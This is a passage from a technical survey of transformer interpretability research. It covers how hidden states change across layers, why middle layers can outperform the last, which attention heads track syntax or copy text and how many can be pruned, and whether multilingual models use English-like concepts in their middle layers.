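Most comparisons between models mix the effects of design, size, data and training. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compares three six-layer transformers that differ only in their training objective. One was trained as the encoder of a translation system, one to predict the next token from left to right, and one to fill in masked tokens, as BERT does. The findings held across two language pairs, several amounts of data and different random starting weights.

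The mutual information estimates used hidden states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted into 10,000 clusters at each layer. In the left-to-right model, information about the input token fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top. It fell much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

The training objectives explain these differences. In a left-to-right model, the top hidden state at "France" has to predict the next word, so information about "France" is useful there only as far as it helps that prediction. The encoder of a translation system passes its final hidden states to the decoder instead of predicting words itself, and the decoder needs information about which words the source sentence contains and in what order. A masked model has to predict the word at the same position, so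 it first gathers context, which loses some information about the word's identity, and then turns the result back into a specific word.

The recovery in the masked model could have been simple copying, since its input and output words were the same in this test. Voita and colleagues therefore looked at tokens that masked training had replaced with random words. Information about the random word fell from layer to layer while information about the original word rose, so the model was reconstructing the original word from its context. In the left-to-right model, information about the next token rose in the same way.

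They also checked what each hidden state had in common with its nearest neighbours in the same layer. Occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" mixed together in the translation and left-to-right models but separated again in the masked model. At its top layer, the translation encoder still arranged words by their position in the sentence, while the other two models gradually lost this order. In the left-to-right model, neighbours became less likely to share the previous word and more likely to share the next one.

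Grammatical information followed the same pattern. The test used tags that describe what a word combines with on its left and on its right. In the left-to-right model, the left-hand part of the tag first became more prominent, then faded as the right-hand part formed. In the masked model, the tags lost importance in the upper layers, which fits the drop that probing studies found near the top of BERT.

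Comparisons using PWCCA confirmed that the training objective affected the hidden states far more than the random starting weights did. The translation and masked models were closer to each other than to the left-to-right model. In the translation encoder, each layer changed the hidden states less than the previous one did, but the other two models showed no such steady decline.

Voita and colleagues also blocked attention to one token at one layer and measured how far the hidden states of the other tokens moved. Rare words generally had the most influence. Their influence was extreme in the first layer of the translation encoder and throughout the left-to-right model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. One possible reason was that masked training discourages reliance on single words, because any input word may be missing or wrong. When they retrained the other two models with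 10% of input words replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. This is firmer evidence than the comparisons of geometry because the retraining changed the suspected cause directly.

### Why middle layers can beat the last one

If a model's top layers specialise in predicting a word, an earlier layer may represent the text better for other purposes. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, such as classifying texts and grouping them by topic. The models included BERT, Llama 3 and Pythia, a family of open left-to-right models. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers slightly overstates the gain, but the middle layers also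 did better when the scores were averaged over all 32 tasks. Tikhomirova and Wulff's probes for word meaning likewise did best before the final layer.

To explain the result, Skean and colleagues measured how evenly the hidden states of a prompt spread over different directions:

entropy = −Σ p(i) · log p(i)

Here p(i) is direction i's share of the hidden states' total squared length. In Pythia the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it stayed fairly high throughout. An image model that predicts patches in sequence showed the same drop, but four image models with other objectives did not. Skean and colleagues concluded that training to predict the next item makes the middle layers compress their input, filtering out details that later layers don't need.

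*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the dip to a single token. In the middle layers of many left-to-right models, the first token's hidden state grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If its squared length is 1,000 times that of all the others combined, at least 99.9% of the total squared length lies along one direction, however varied the other tokens are. In Llama 3 8B, removing the first MLP's output at the first token kept entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of letting it fall to 0.02. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that such extreme values appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

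The dip in entropy is therefore poor evidence that the middle layers filter out details of the text. The better task scores remain valid because they don't depend on the entropy measure, but their cause is less clear. The low entropy also doesn't necessarily conflict with the high intrinsic dimension that Cheng and colleagues found in central layers. They represented each text by its last token, so the first token's huge vector was not among the points they compared.

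A few large values had already misled researchers studying older models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five dimensions accounted for most of the variation in similarity between tokens. Removing a single dimension often completely changed which tokens counted as similar, yet these dimensions had little effect on the models' behaviour. The paper recommends standardising all dimensions before comparing hidden states.

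Studies that use different measures on different models are hard to combine. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) applied one protocol to 31 models and 30 tasks. They identified the main directions of the hidden states after each layer, treated the sequence of layers as a path, and located its sharpest bend. They also measured retention, the overlap between each text's nearest neighbours in adjacent layers. If two sets of ten neighbours share eight, retention is 8/12, because the sets together contain twelve different texts.

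| Type of model | Number of models | Relative depth of sharpest bend | Retention in last third of layers minus first third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders trained to represent texts | 13 | 0.56 | +0.015 |
| Left-to-right models adapted to represent texts | 12 | 0.89 | +0.144 |
| General left-to-right models | 6 | 0.78 | +0.121 |

In models built on left-to-right designs, the main directions bent most sharply well above the middle, and local neighbourhoods became more stable towards the top. In encoders, the bend came near the middle and retention hardly changed. The difference between designs therefore extends well beyond the small models of Voita and colleagues, and findings about BERT's middle layers may not carry over to GPT-like models. However, these existing models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot show whether design causes the difference. The measures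 also had different uses. Retention helped Jiang and colleagues predict which models would do well on the tasks, but not which layers they could remove.

### Separating syntax from meaning

Researchers can link geometry to content by comparing matched sentences. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, using about 2,000 short English sentences. Each sentence had a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" was paired with "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Each sentence also had a paraphrase with a different structure.

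They avoided CKA because it had given weak signals in similar earlier work. They instead measured whether sentences that are neighbours in one set have twins or paraphrases that are neighbours in the other. The score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random pairs.

For syntax twins, similarity was above 0.7 at every layer. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, highest in the middle layers, and did not clearly fall until the last layer. The high early score for syntax is not very surprising, because most parts of speech can be recognised from the words alone, as the probes on BERT's embeddings showed.

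To separate the two components, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the hidden states of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, so that differences in meaning would largely cancel out. For meaning, they averaged a sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed the part of each sentence vector x that pointed along the relevant average c:

x′ = x − (x · c / ‖c‖²) · c

Removing the meaning average made paraphrases much less similar, mainly in the middle layers. It hardly affected syntax twins, no more than removing the average of an unrelated sentence did. Removing the syntax average made both syntax twins and paraphrases less similar, so meaning seemed to depend on syntax more than syntax depended on meaning.

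A second test does not show that meaning depends on syntax. A linear classifier identified the sequence of parts of speech with 85% accuracy, which fell to 10% without the syntax component and did not change without the meaning component. The right paraphrase was among a sentence's three closest matches 85% of the time. This fell to 66% without the meaning component and rose to 90% without the syntax component. There is good evidence that syntax and meaning are partly separable, but whether meaning appears to depend on syntax varies with the measure.

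The depth profiles fit the weaker version of the BERT findings, in which syntax is available throughout and meaning takes more layers to develop. Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B gave similar results, although Gemma's profile for meaning peaked much earlier and then dipped. The sentences had at most ten words, and in the central layers the two averages together accounted for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length. Acevedo and colleagues did not alter hidden states while the model generated text, so it is still unknown whether later layers use the two components separately.

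### Questions that need knowledge or reasoning

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how models process questions that mostly require recall and questions that mostly require reasoning. The recall questions came from SciQ (science) and BioMixQA (biomedicine), and the reasoning questions came from LogiQA (logic) and MathQA (mathematics). The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B.

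They appended either the correct answer or a wrong option to each question and compared the hidden states at the last token, h⁺ and h⁻:

adjusted similarity = cos(h⁺, h⁻) − average cosine for random pairs

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Subtracting the average corrects for any general tendency of hidden states to point the same way. Correct and wrong answers were generally further apart for the knowledge questions than for the reasoning questions. The four question sets differed most in the early layers and less from the middle onwards.

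Wang and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the correct option before the model answered. By this measure, the two kinds of question diverged later. Probe accuracy on knowledge questions rose through the middle and late layers of all three models. In Llama and OLMo, accuracy on reasoning questions stayed close to the score from always guessing the most common option. In Qwen, it began to rise around layer 20 of 28, reaching 0.46 on LogiQA and 0.35 on MathQA, against guessing scores of 0.28 and 0.24. Accuracy remained higher on knowledge questions when Wang and colleagues swapped the two groups' prompt templates.

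A low probe score on a mathematics problem may mean that the model hasn't solved it yet. Qwen2.5 7B answered 38.6% of the MathQA questions correctly with a standard prompt and 83.3% when asked to reason step by step, so for many problems the answer probably isn't anywhere in the model before it starts writing.

An even simpler possible explanation for the early difference in geometry is the wording of the answers. Wrong answers to reasoning questions are often close to the correct answer and worded similarly, while wrong answers to factual questions tend to name something different. Early hidden states still depend heavily on the words, so similar wording alone could bring correct and wrong answers closer together.

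Another early-layer measure also depended on wording. In Qwen2.5 7B, the number of hidden-state dimensions close to zero in the first four layers varied across 24 question sets. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every question largely reshuffled the ranking of the sets (the new and original rankings had a correlation of 0.37). Knowledge and reasoning questions did not differ significantly on this measure before or after the change.

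## Attention heads: what single heads do and which can be removed

Probes and geometric measures describe the whole hidden state after a layer, so they can't show which part of the layer produced a change. Single attention heads are a smaller unit to study. The 12-layer BERT has 144 of them, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 16,128. Researchers have identified clear functions for some heads but have removed many others with little effect.

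### Judging a head by its pattern, output or removal

A head's attention weights come from a softmax over the matches between the query q(i) and the keys k(j):

a(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d), summed over all available positions m

Here d is the number of dimensions in a query. The head multiplies each vector h(j) · W, called a value vector, by its weight and adds up the results.

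A head's attention pattern is the easiest part of it to inspect. Averaging the weights over many sentences may show, for example, that a head usually attends to the previous token. But Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weights alone don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a value vector of length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to one of length 10. The two contributions have lengths 0.09 and 1, so the position with the smaller weight contributes about eleven times as much.

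Researchers can also measure the length of the head's output or its direct contribution to the score for "Paris". The direct contribution leaves out the head's effects through later layers, but ablation includes them. Some studies set the head's output to zero, and others replace it with its average over many inputs, which keeps the hidden state closer to what later layers normally receive.

### Heads that track grammar in BERT

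*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested whether single heads in the 12-layer BERT follow grammatical relations. It treated each head as a classifier that needs no training, whose prediction for each word is the other word that gets the most attention. Many related words are usually a fixed distance apart, such as "the" and the noun right after it, so the paper compared each head with the best fixed-distance rule (for example, "always pick the word two places to the left").

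| Relation | Layer of best head | Head's accuracy (%) | Best fixed-distance rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner and its noun | 8 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 8 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and its verb | 4 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 9 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun and the noun it modifies | 4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and its verb | 8 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
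| All relations together | 7 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads are therefore good at one relation, but none is good at grammar in general. For every relation that Clark and colleagues list, the best head is in layers 4 to 9, which fits the probing studies that found syntax easiest to read in the middle layers. A head in layer 5 also linked expressions to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system.

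BERT's heads together hold more information about syntax than any single head does. A probe that combined the attention weights of all 144 heads with word vectors from outside BERT found the word that each word depends on 77% of the time. The same probe was right 30% of the time when the attention weights came from a BERT whose layers had random weights.

*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) replicated the main result on the 24-layer BERT. The model's best head for direct objects was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 40.5% for a fixed-distance rule and 12.9% for an untrained model. The best head in RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more data, reached 69.3%. Building a complete sentence tree from one head's attention weights was hardly better than linking every word to its neighbour.

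Other kinds of head also cluster by depth. In BERT's lowest layers, some heads spread their attention so widely that no word gets more than about 10%, so their output is roughly an average of the sentence. Heads that attend mainly to the previous or next token are most common in the early layers. Heads in the same layer generally have similar attention patterns.

### Whether attention weights show influence

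In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to the separator tokens that mark the end of each text. The behavior of the direct-object head suggests that heads attend to separators when their particular function doesn't apply. At nouns, this head tends to attend to the verb, and at most other words it attends to a separator. Small changes in attention to separators also had very little effect on BERT's predictions from layer 5 upwards. Clark and colleagues also considered whether separators collect a summary of the text for other heads to use. If so, heads at the separator positions should attend broadly to the text, but over 90% of their attention goes to the separators themselves.

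So a head can have a large attention weight while doing almost nothing. Earlier in 2019, Jain and Wallace had objected more broadly that attention weights often don't match other measures of a word's importance, and that researchers can change them substantially without changing a model's predictions. Attention is also harder to interpret in the upper layers. By then the hidden state at "France" also contains information from other words, so attention to that position isn't necessarily attention to the word.

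Clark and colleagues reply that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, and a head that tracks direct objects is evidence of that even if a given prediction doesn't depend on it. This defends their finding but doesn't settle whether such heads influence the model's predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) proposes using ablation to find out, on the grounds that a head has a causal role if removing it damages one ability and spares others. This is a good answer for heads that pass the test, although it doesn't establish whether the attention pattern explains the effect.

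### Removing heads from translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, combined all three ways of judging a head. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French. Each encoder had six layers of eight heads, or 48 in total. To rank the heads, they started from the score of the word the model chose and traced it backwards, dividing it among the components that had contributed to it. In each layer, a few heads were much more important than the rest. Most of these did one of three jobs:

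- Positional heads gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring position, either just before or just after the current token, at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads picked out a particular relation, such as that between verb and object, at least 10% more accurately than a fixed-distance rule.
- One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. In a model trained on film subtitles, it chose the rarest token 66% of the time, and one of the two rarest 83% of the time, in sentences with at least one fairly uncommon token.

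The rare-word head may help explain why rare words had such extreme influence in the first layer of the translation encoder from the previous section. The syntactic heads also varied with the training text. For English to Russian, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time on subtitles, compared with 45% for the fixed rule. On the other dataset, the best head was right 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the rule. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because subtitles contain many more first- and second-person subjects, and a Russian verb's form depends on whether its subject is first, second or third person.

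To find out whether the other heads mattered, they multiplied each head's output by a gate g and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ · Σ P(g(i) ≠ 0), summed over all heads i

Training can't directly minimise the number of open gates, because a count jumps from one whole number to the next and gives training no slope to follow. They therefore made each gate a random number between 0 and 1, with some probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, and penalised the expected number of open gates. A larger λ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost certain to be fully open or fully closed, so they could delete the heads whose gates were closed.

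BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The English–Russian model for subtitles lost only 0.25 BLEU when 4 of its 48 encoder heads remained. On the other dataset, which has longer sentences, 10 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. Positional and syntactic heads remained longest. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for every identified job.

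In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads without further training. Their English–French translation model had 96 encoder heads. They removed these one at a time, and only eight removals changed BLEU significantly, four of them for the better. Keeping just one head in a layer, with the other layers intact, made little difference in most layers of the translation model. It made no significant difference in any layer of a 12-layer BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

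To remove heads from the whole model, they needed a quick way to rank them. They put a switch ξ in front of each head's output, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and calculated how steeply the model's loss changes with the switch:

importance = average of |∂loss/∂ξ| = average of |head output · ∂loss/∂(head output)|

The score is averaged over many inputs, and the absolute value stops inputs where the head helps from cancelling those where it hurts. It estimates the effect of an ablation without running one for every head, but it assumes that the loss changes linearly as the switch moves from 1 to 0. When Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked heads first, they could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance noticeably fell, and removing more made it drop sharply.

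### Why attention to the source sentence is harder to replace

The share of heads that can be removed depends on the kind of attention. Michel and colleagues could remove 80% of the self-attention heads in either the encoder or the decoder and still get about 30 BLEU, down from 36. Removing more than 60% of the heads through which the decoder attends to the encoder ruined the translations. In the decoder's last layer, keeping only the best of these heads lowered the score by 13.6 BLEU. When Voita and colleagues put gates on every head, the encoder's self-attention heads were again removed first. The remaining heads in the decoder's lower layers were mostly self-attention heads, and those in its upper layers mostly attended to the source sentence.

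*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) helps explain the difference. The researchers trained models in which each self-attention head always attends mostly to the previous, current or next token, regardless of the text. On a small English–German dataset, this model scored 30.3 BLEU, against 30.0 for an ordinary transformer. When they also made the decoder's attention to the source sentence depend only on position, the score fell to 21.1.

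Self-attention often gathers information from nearby words, and a fixed pattern can do much of this. The MLPs also seem to make up for some of the lost flexibility. In a model with four layers in each stack, removing all MLPs lowered BLEU by 3.2 points with fixed self-attention and by 1.8 with learned self-attention. But the decoder's MLPs can't supply a source word that attention hasn't brought over, and a fixed pattern leads to the wrong word whenever the two languages order their words differently. Fixing all attention lowered the BLEU score by about half for English to Japanese, where word order differs greatly, and by about an eighth for English to French, though the French training set was also far larger.

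But translation doesn't always need many heads to attend to the source sentence. Weiqiu You and colleagues trained a model with a single learned head, in the decoder's last layer, and it scored about 28 BLEU on the English–German dataset. The damage Michel and colleagues caused by removing heads from the last layer therefore partly reflects how training had distributed functions among their model's heads.

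### When other heads make up for a missing one

Removing one head at a time can make every head look unimportant. Suppose two heads each add 3 points to the score for "Paris", and the model needs 2 points to choose it. Removing either head leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both makes it wrong. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in models that process images as well as text. Replacing the outputs of the eight most specialised of 16 heads with their averages lowered benchmark scores by 0.18 on average, and so did replacing those of the eight least specialised. Replacing all 16 caused large losses on tasks that depend on the image.

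In this example, the second head does the same thing whether or not the first is present. A later head can also change its output in response to a removal, because its input has changed. Hu and colleagues cite evidence of this kind, in which the model partly compensates for ablated heads. Layer normalisation can add to the effect, because it scales up what is left if a removal shortens the vector. To tell duplication from a change in behaviour, researchers have to measure the other heads' outputs before and after the removal, because they can't separate the two using a single accuracy figure.

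Further training allows a third kind of compensation. As Voita and colleagues closed more gates, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. They had frozen the decoder so that it could not compensate for the lost encoder heads, but the remaining encoder heads could still adapt. This probably explains much of why removing 38 of 48 encoder heads lowered their score by only 0.15 BLEU, while Michel and colleagues lost about 6 BLEU when they removed a similar share without retraining, although the models also differed in size and language. The result after retraining shows that a small set of heads is enough for the task, but not that the deleted heads did nothing in the original model.

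The extra heads may help during training even if they can be removed afterward. Voita and colleagues cut one model from 144 heads of all types to 36. The smaller model scored 29.06 BLEU, against 29.6 for the full model. A model trained from the start with the same 36 heads scored 28.56.

### Copying heads in decoder models

In left-to-right models, the best-studied heads copy from earlier text. If a prompt contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, an induction head at the second "Mr" attends to "Dursley" and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. This takes at least two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the hidden state at "Dursley" records that "Mr" came before it. The induction head then attends to the position with that record. Elhage and colleagues first described the mechanism in small models without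 MLPs.

Many researchers came to see induction heads as the main reason language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with another candidate, function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave the models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, and measured how much attention each head gave to the token it should copy next.

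Function-vector heads carry information about the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples of a task, inserted this average into prompts whose example answers were shuffled, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then compared the top 2% of heads on this score with the top 2% on a score for induction heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. Induction heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, and function-vector heads were in slightly later layers.

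When Yin and Steinhardt first removed either induction heads or function-vector heads, the models became less accurate on new tasks. But heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated, so removing induction heads also removed some heads that carried task information. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* cites the loss of few-shot learning after removing induction heads as strong evidence of specialisation, but much of that loss probably came from removing function-vector heads at the same time.

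Earlier work had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm on this measure than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, and none changed in the other direction.

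Other studies have found specialised heads in larger and newer models. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes a small set of retrieval heads that attend to related passages far back in the text, while most heads attend to nearby text. Its method saves memory by keeping distant tokens available only to the retrieval heads. *Head Pursuit* (2025) finds heads whose outputs correspond to topics such as colours or numbers. *Focusing on Language* (2025) reports that disabling the 2% of heads most important for a language harms predictions in that language more than disabling random heads does. Later sections cover heads that carry translation and heads that extract facts.

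### Heads that attend to the first token

Many heads in large left-to-right models give most of their attention to the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B give this token an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

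Like BERT's separators, the first token seems to let a head add very little when it has nothing useful to copy. The head must still attend to something, since its attention weights always add up to one. The first token suits this purpose because its hidden state contains nothing from the rest of the text. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the marker the smallest, so the head adds very little unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

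Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads keep the hidden states of different tokens from blending together over many layers. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much more widely through Gemma 7B if the start marker was missing. They also found that idle heads hardly appeared in small models they trained on 128-token texts, but became common in those trained on longer texts.

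Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, permanently removed the heads that attend most to the start marker, which were concentrated in the deeper layers of the models they studied. On multiple-choice tests, removing 12.5% of heads lowered average accuracy from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma 3 4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3 4B. But on mathematics problems that require a written solution, the same removal lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 86.1% to 31.7%. Some of the removed heads are evidently needed for abilities that multiple-choice tests barely measure.

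Removing the start marker does much more damage. Barbero and colleagues found that leaving it out raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in a small model that always had it during training. This fits the idea that heads idle by attending to the marker. Removing an idle head barely changes the hidden states, but without the marker, all such heads have to attend to real words and copy information they normally would not.

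Attention to the first token is still an imperfect sign that a head is idle. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared it with 11 other signs in 14 models. They chose heads separately for each input and set those heads' outputs to zero. Using attention to the first token, they could switch off an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other signs for each model raised the average to 12.2%. The best sign was usually a small output compared with other heads in the same layer. The difference was largest in the OLMo 2 models, where the share rose from at most about 2% to between 8 and 21%. The 12.2% figure is somewhat too high because the best of the 11 signs was picked on the same test, and it may not hold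 for harder tasks, given the mathematics result from Sok and colleagues.

Some newer models let heads stay idle, for example by adding a term to the softmax that absorbs unused attention. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that many heads can be removed under the ordinary softmax. When the attention weights can add up to less than one, heads specialise more strongly and the model depends on all the necessary ones together. Heads may therefore be easy to remove partly because of the ordinary softmax. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that in DeepSeek-V4, which has the extra term, the first token can still receive substantial attention, so researchers have to count both the token and the term as outlets for unused attention when they estimate how active a head is.

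## Translation: where meaning is separated from language

Translation lets researchers vary meaning and language separately. "The cat is asleep" and "Le chat dort" mean the same thing but share almost no tokens, so similar hidden states can't come from similar wording. Researchers can also keep the source sentence and ask for German instead of Chinese, which changes the language of the correct answer but not its meaning.

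The results bear on whether a model has a shared space for different languages and whether it has shared machinery for processing them. In a shared space, "cat" and "chat" lead to similar hidden states, and later layers can use either one. With shared machinery, the same heads and MLPs process both languages. A model could have shared machinery without a shared space. For example, one head could copy the source word to the final position for every pair of languages, but copy a French-specific vector in one case and a German-specific vector in another.

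### Probes of translation encoders

Some of the first layer-by-layer evidence came from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a memory vector at each step. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained translation systems built from two-layer LSTMs, then probed each layer for part of speech. For German, accuracy was 91.1% on the word vectors, 93.6% after layer 1 and 93.5% after layer 2. For French, it was 92.1%, 95.1% and 94.6%. Accuracy was usually highest after layer 1, though layer 2 was better for Czech words spelled out as characters. Adding the second layer still improved translation, by 1.11 BLEU from Arabic to Hebrew. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers represent word structure and higher layers represent meaning, but they didn't test for meaning,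 and accuracy mostly differed by less than a point between the two layers.

The comparison between target languages is more informative. Probes on German sentences were right 93.5% of the time when the system had learned to translate into English, 92.7% when it had learned to translate into Arabic, and 89.3% when it had only learned to reproduce the German. A network can reproduce a sentence by memorising its words, but learning to translate apparently made the encoder represent more of the grammar.

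*An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato and Tiedemann, 2018) repeated the exercise with six-layer transformers that translate English into seven languages. The probe was a small decoder that took the frozen encoder's hidden states as input and output one label per word. The table gives the probe's precision (%) for two of the target languages. The semantic tags are 80 labels for word meaning.

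| Encoder layer | Part of speech, Czech model | Part of speech, Chinese model | Semantic tags, Czech model | Semantic tags, Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| 2 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 84.8 | 84.9 |
| 3 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| 4 | 92.2 | 89.5 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 91.7 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| 6 | 87.1 | 83.0 | 86.3 | 86.0 |

The probe's score for part of speech peaks in an early layer and then falls, while its score for semantic tags improves by about two points across the layers. But part of the fall may come from the probe, which had to predict how many labels to write. In the part-of-speech test on the Czech model, it wrote the wrong number of labels for 2.9% of sentences at layer 2 and 19.1% at layer 6. In the semantic test, which used much shorter sentences (6 words on average, against 21), that rate stayed between 11 and 14%. The semantic gain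 was missing in the Turkish model, which was trained on about 206,000 sentences, compared with 51 million for the Czech model.

The attention weights gave weaker evidence of syntax. The best sentence tree from any single head scored 38.9, compared with 35.1 for linking every word to its neighbour and 88.2 for a trained parser.

Raganato and Tiedemann also reused the encoder from the English-to-German model in a new English-to-Turkish one. The Turkish model's BLEU score rose from 6.9 to 7.8 with the encoder frozen, and to 8.7 when training also updated it. So what an encoder extracts from an English sentence is useful for more than one target language. Since every source sentence was English, the test can't show whether a French sentence with the same meaning would produce similar hidden states.

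*Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers* (2020) found that the encoder does some of the translating as well as reading the source. It used the decoder's output classifier to look for translated words in the encoder of an English–German transformer. Accuracy was unexpectedly high at the embeddings and rose by similar amounts at each layer. In an encoder with random weights, accuracy was 23.66% at both the bottom and the top, so the rise comes from training. The trained encoder evidently passes on a good deal of information about which words the decoder will need to output.

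### English words in the middle layers

Left-to-right models have no separate encoder, so one stack of layers both reads the source and writes the translation. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 2 does this. Llama 2's training data was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower). They applied the logit lens at the final position after every layer and tracked the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent. They chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read both probabilities directly.

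In the 80-layer model, neither the English word "flower" nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The lens's predictions were close to uniform over the vocabulary, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. In layers 41 to 70, the entropy fell to 1 or 2 bits and "flower" dominated. The Chinese word became more probable than "flower" only in the last ten layers. Models with 32 and 40 layers showed the same order, and so did a task in which Llama 2 had to fill in a missing word in Chinese.

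One reading is that the model translates into English first and then from English into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer another, in which the middle layers represent the concept of a flower, and the English word lies closest to that concept because the model learned mostly from English. They support this with a measure of how far a hidden state h points towards words at all:

token energy² = average of cos²(h, u(t)) over tokens t / average of cos²(u(s), u(t)) over pairs of tokens

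Here u(t) is the output matrix's vector for token t. The token energy is 1 if h is as close to the word vectors as they are to one another. It stayed around 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to 0.3 as Chinese became the most probable language. Most of the hidden state in the middle layers therefore pointed in directions that barely affect any word's score. The logit lens can't detect information in those directions, though later layers may use it.

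The lens would show English words under either interpretation. The vocabulary has no token for the bare concept of a flower, so the output matrix can only match a hidden state near that concept to the closest words. English also appeared first for most languages when the model only had to repeat a word, which needs no translation. This pattern was weaker than in translation, and it disappeared for Chinese, where the probabilities of the English and Chinese words rose together. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization is the reason, since all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words.

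Which language appears in the middle layers also depends on the model. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) looked at the ten words that the logit lens ranked highest at each layer. These were mostly English in the middle-to-upper layers of Llama 2, but included English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in BLOOM, which was trained on a broader mix of languages. Within each model, the mixture was similar whatever the language of the prompt. A shared space would produce this result, since prompts in all languages would lead to the same region and the training data would determine which words lie nearby. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a model's internal language. For a given model and method, the topic of the text made little difference, but the pattern across layers could differ substantially between models.

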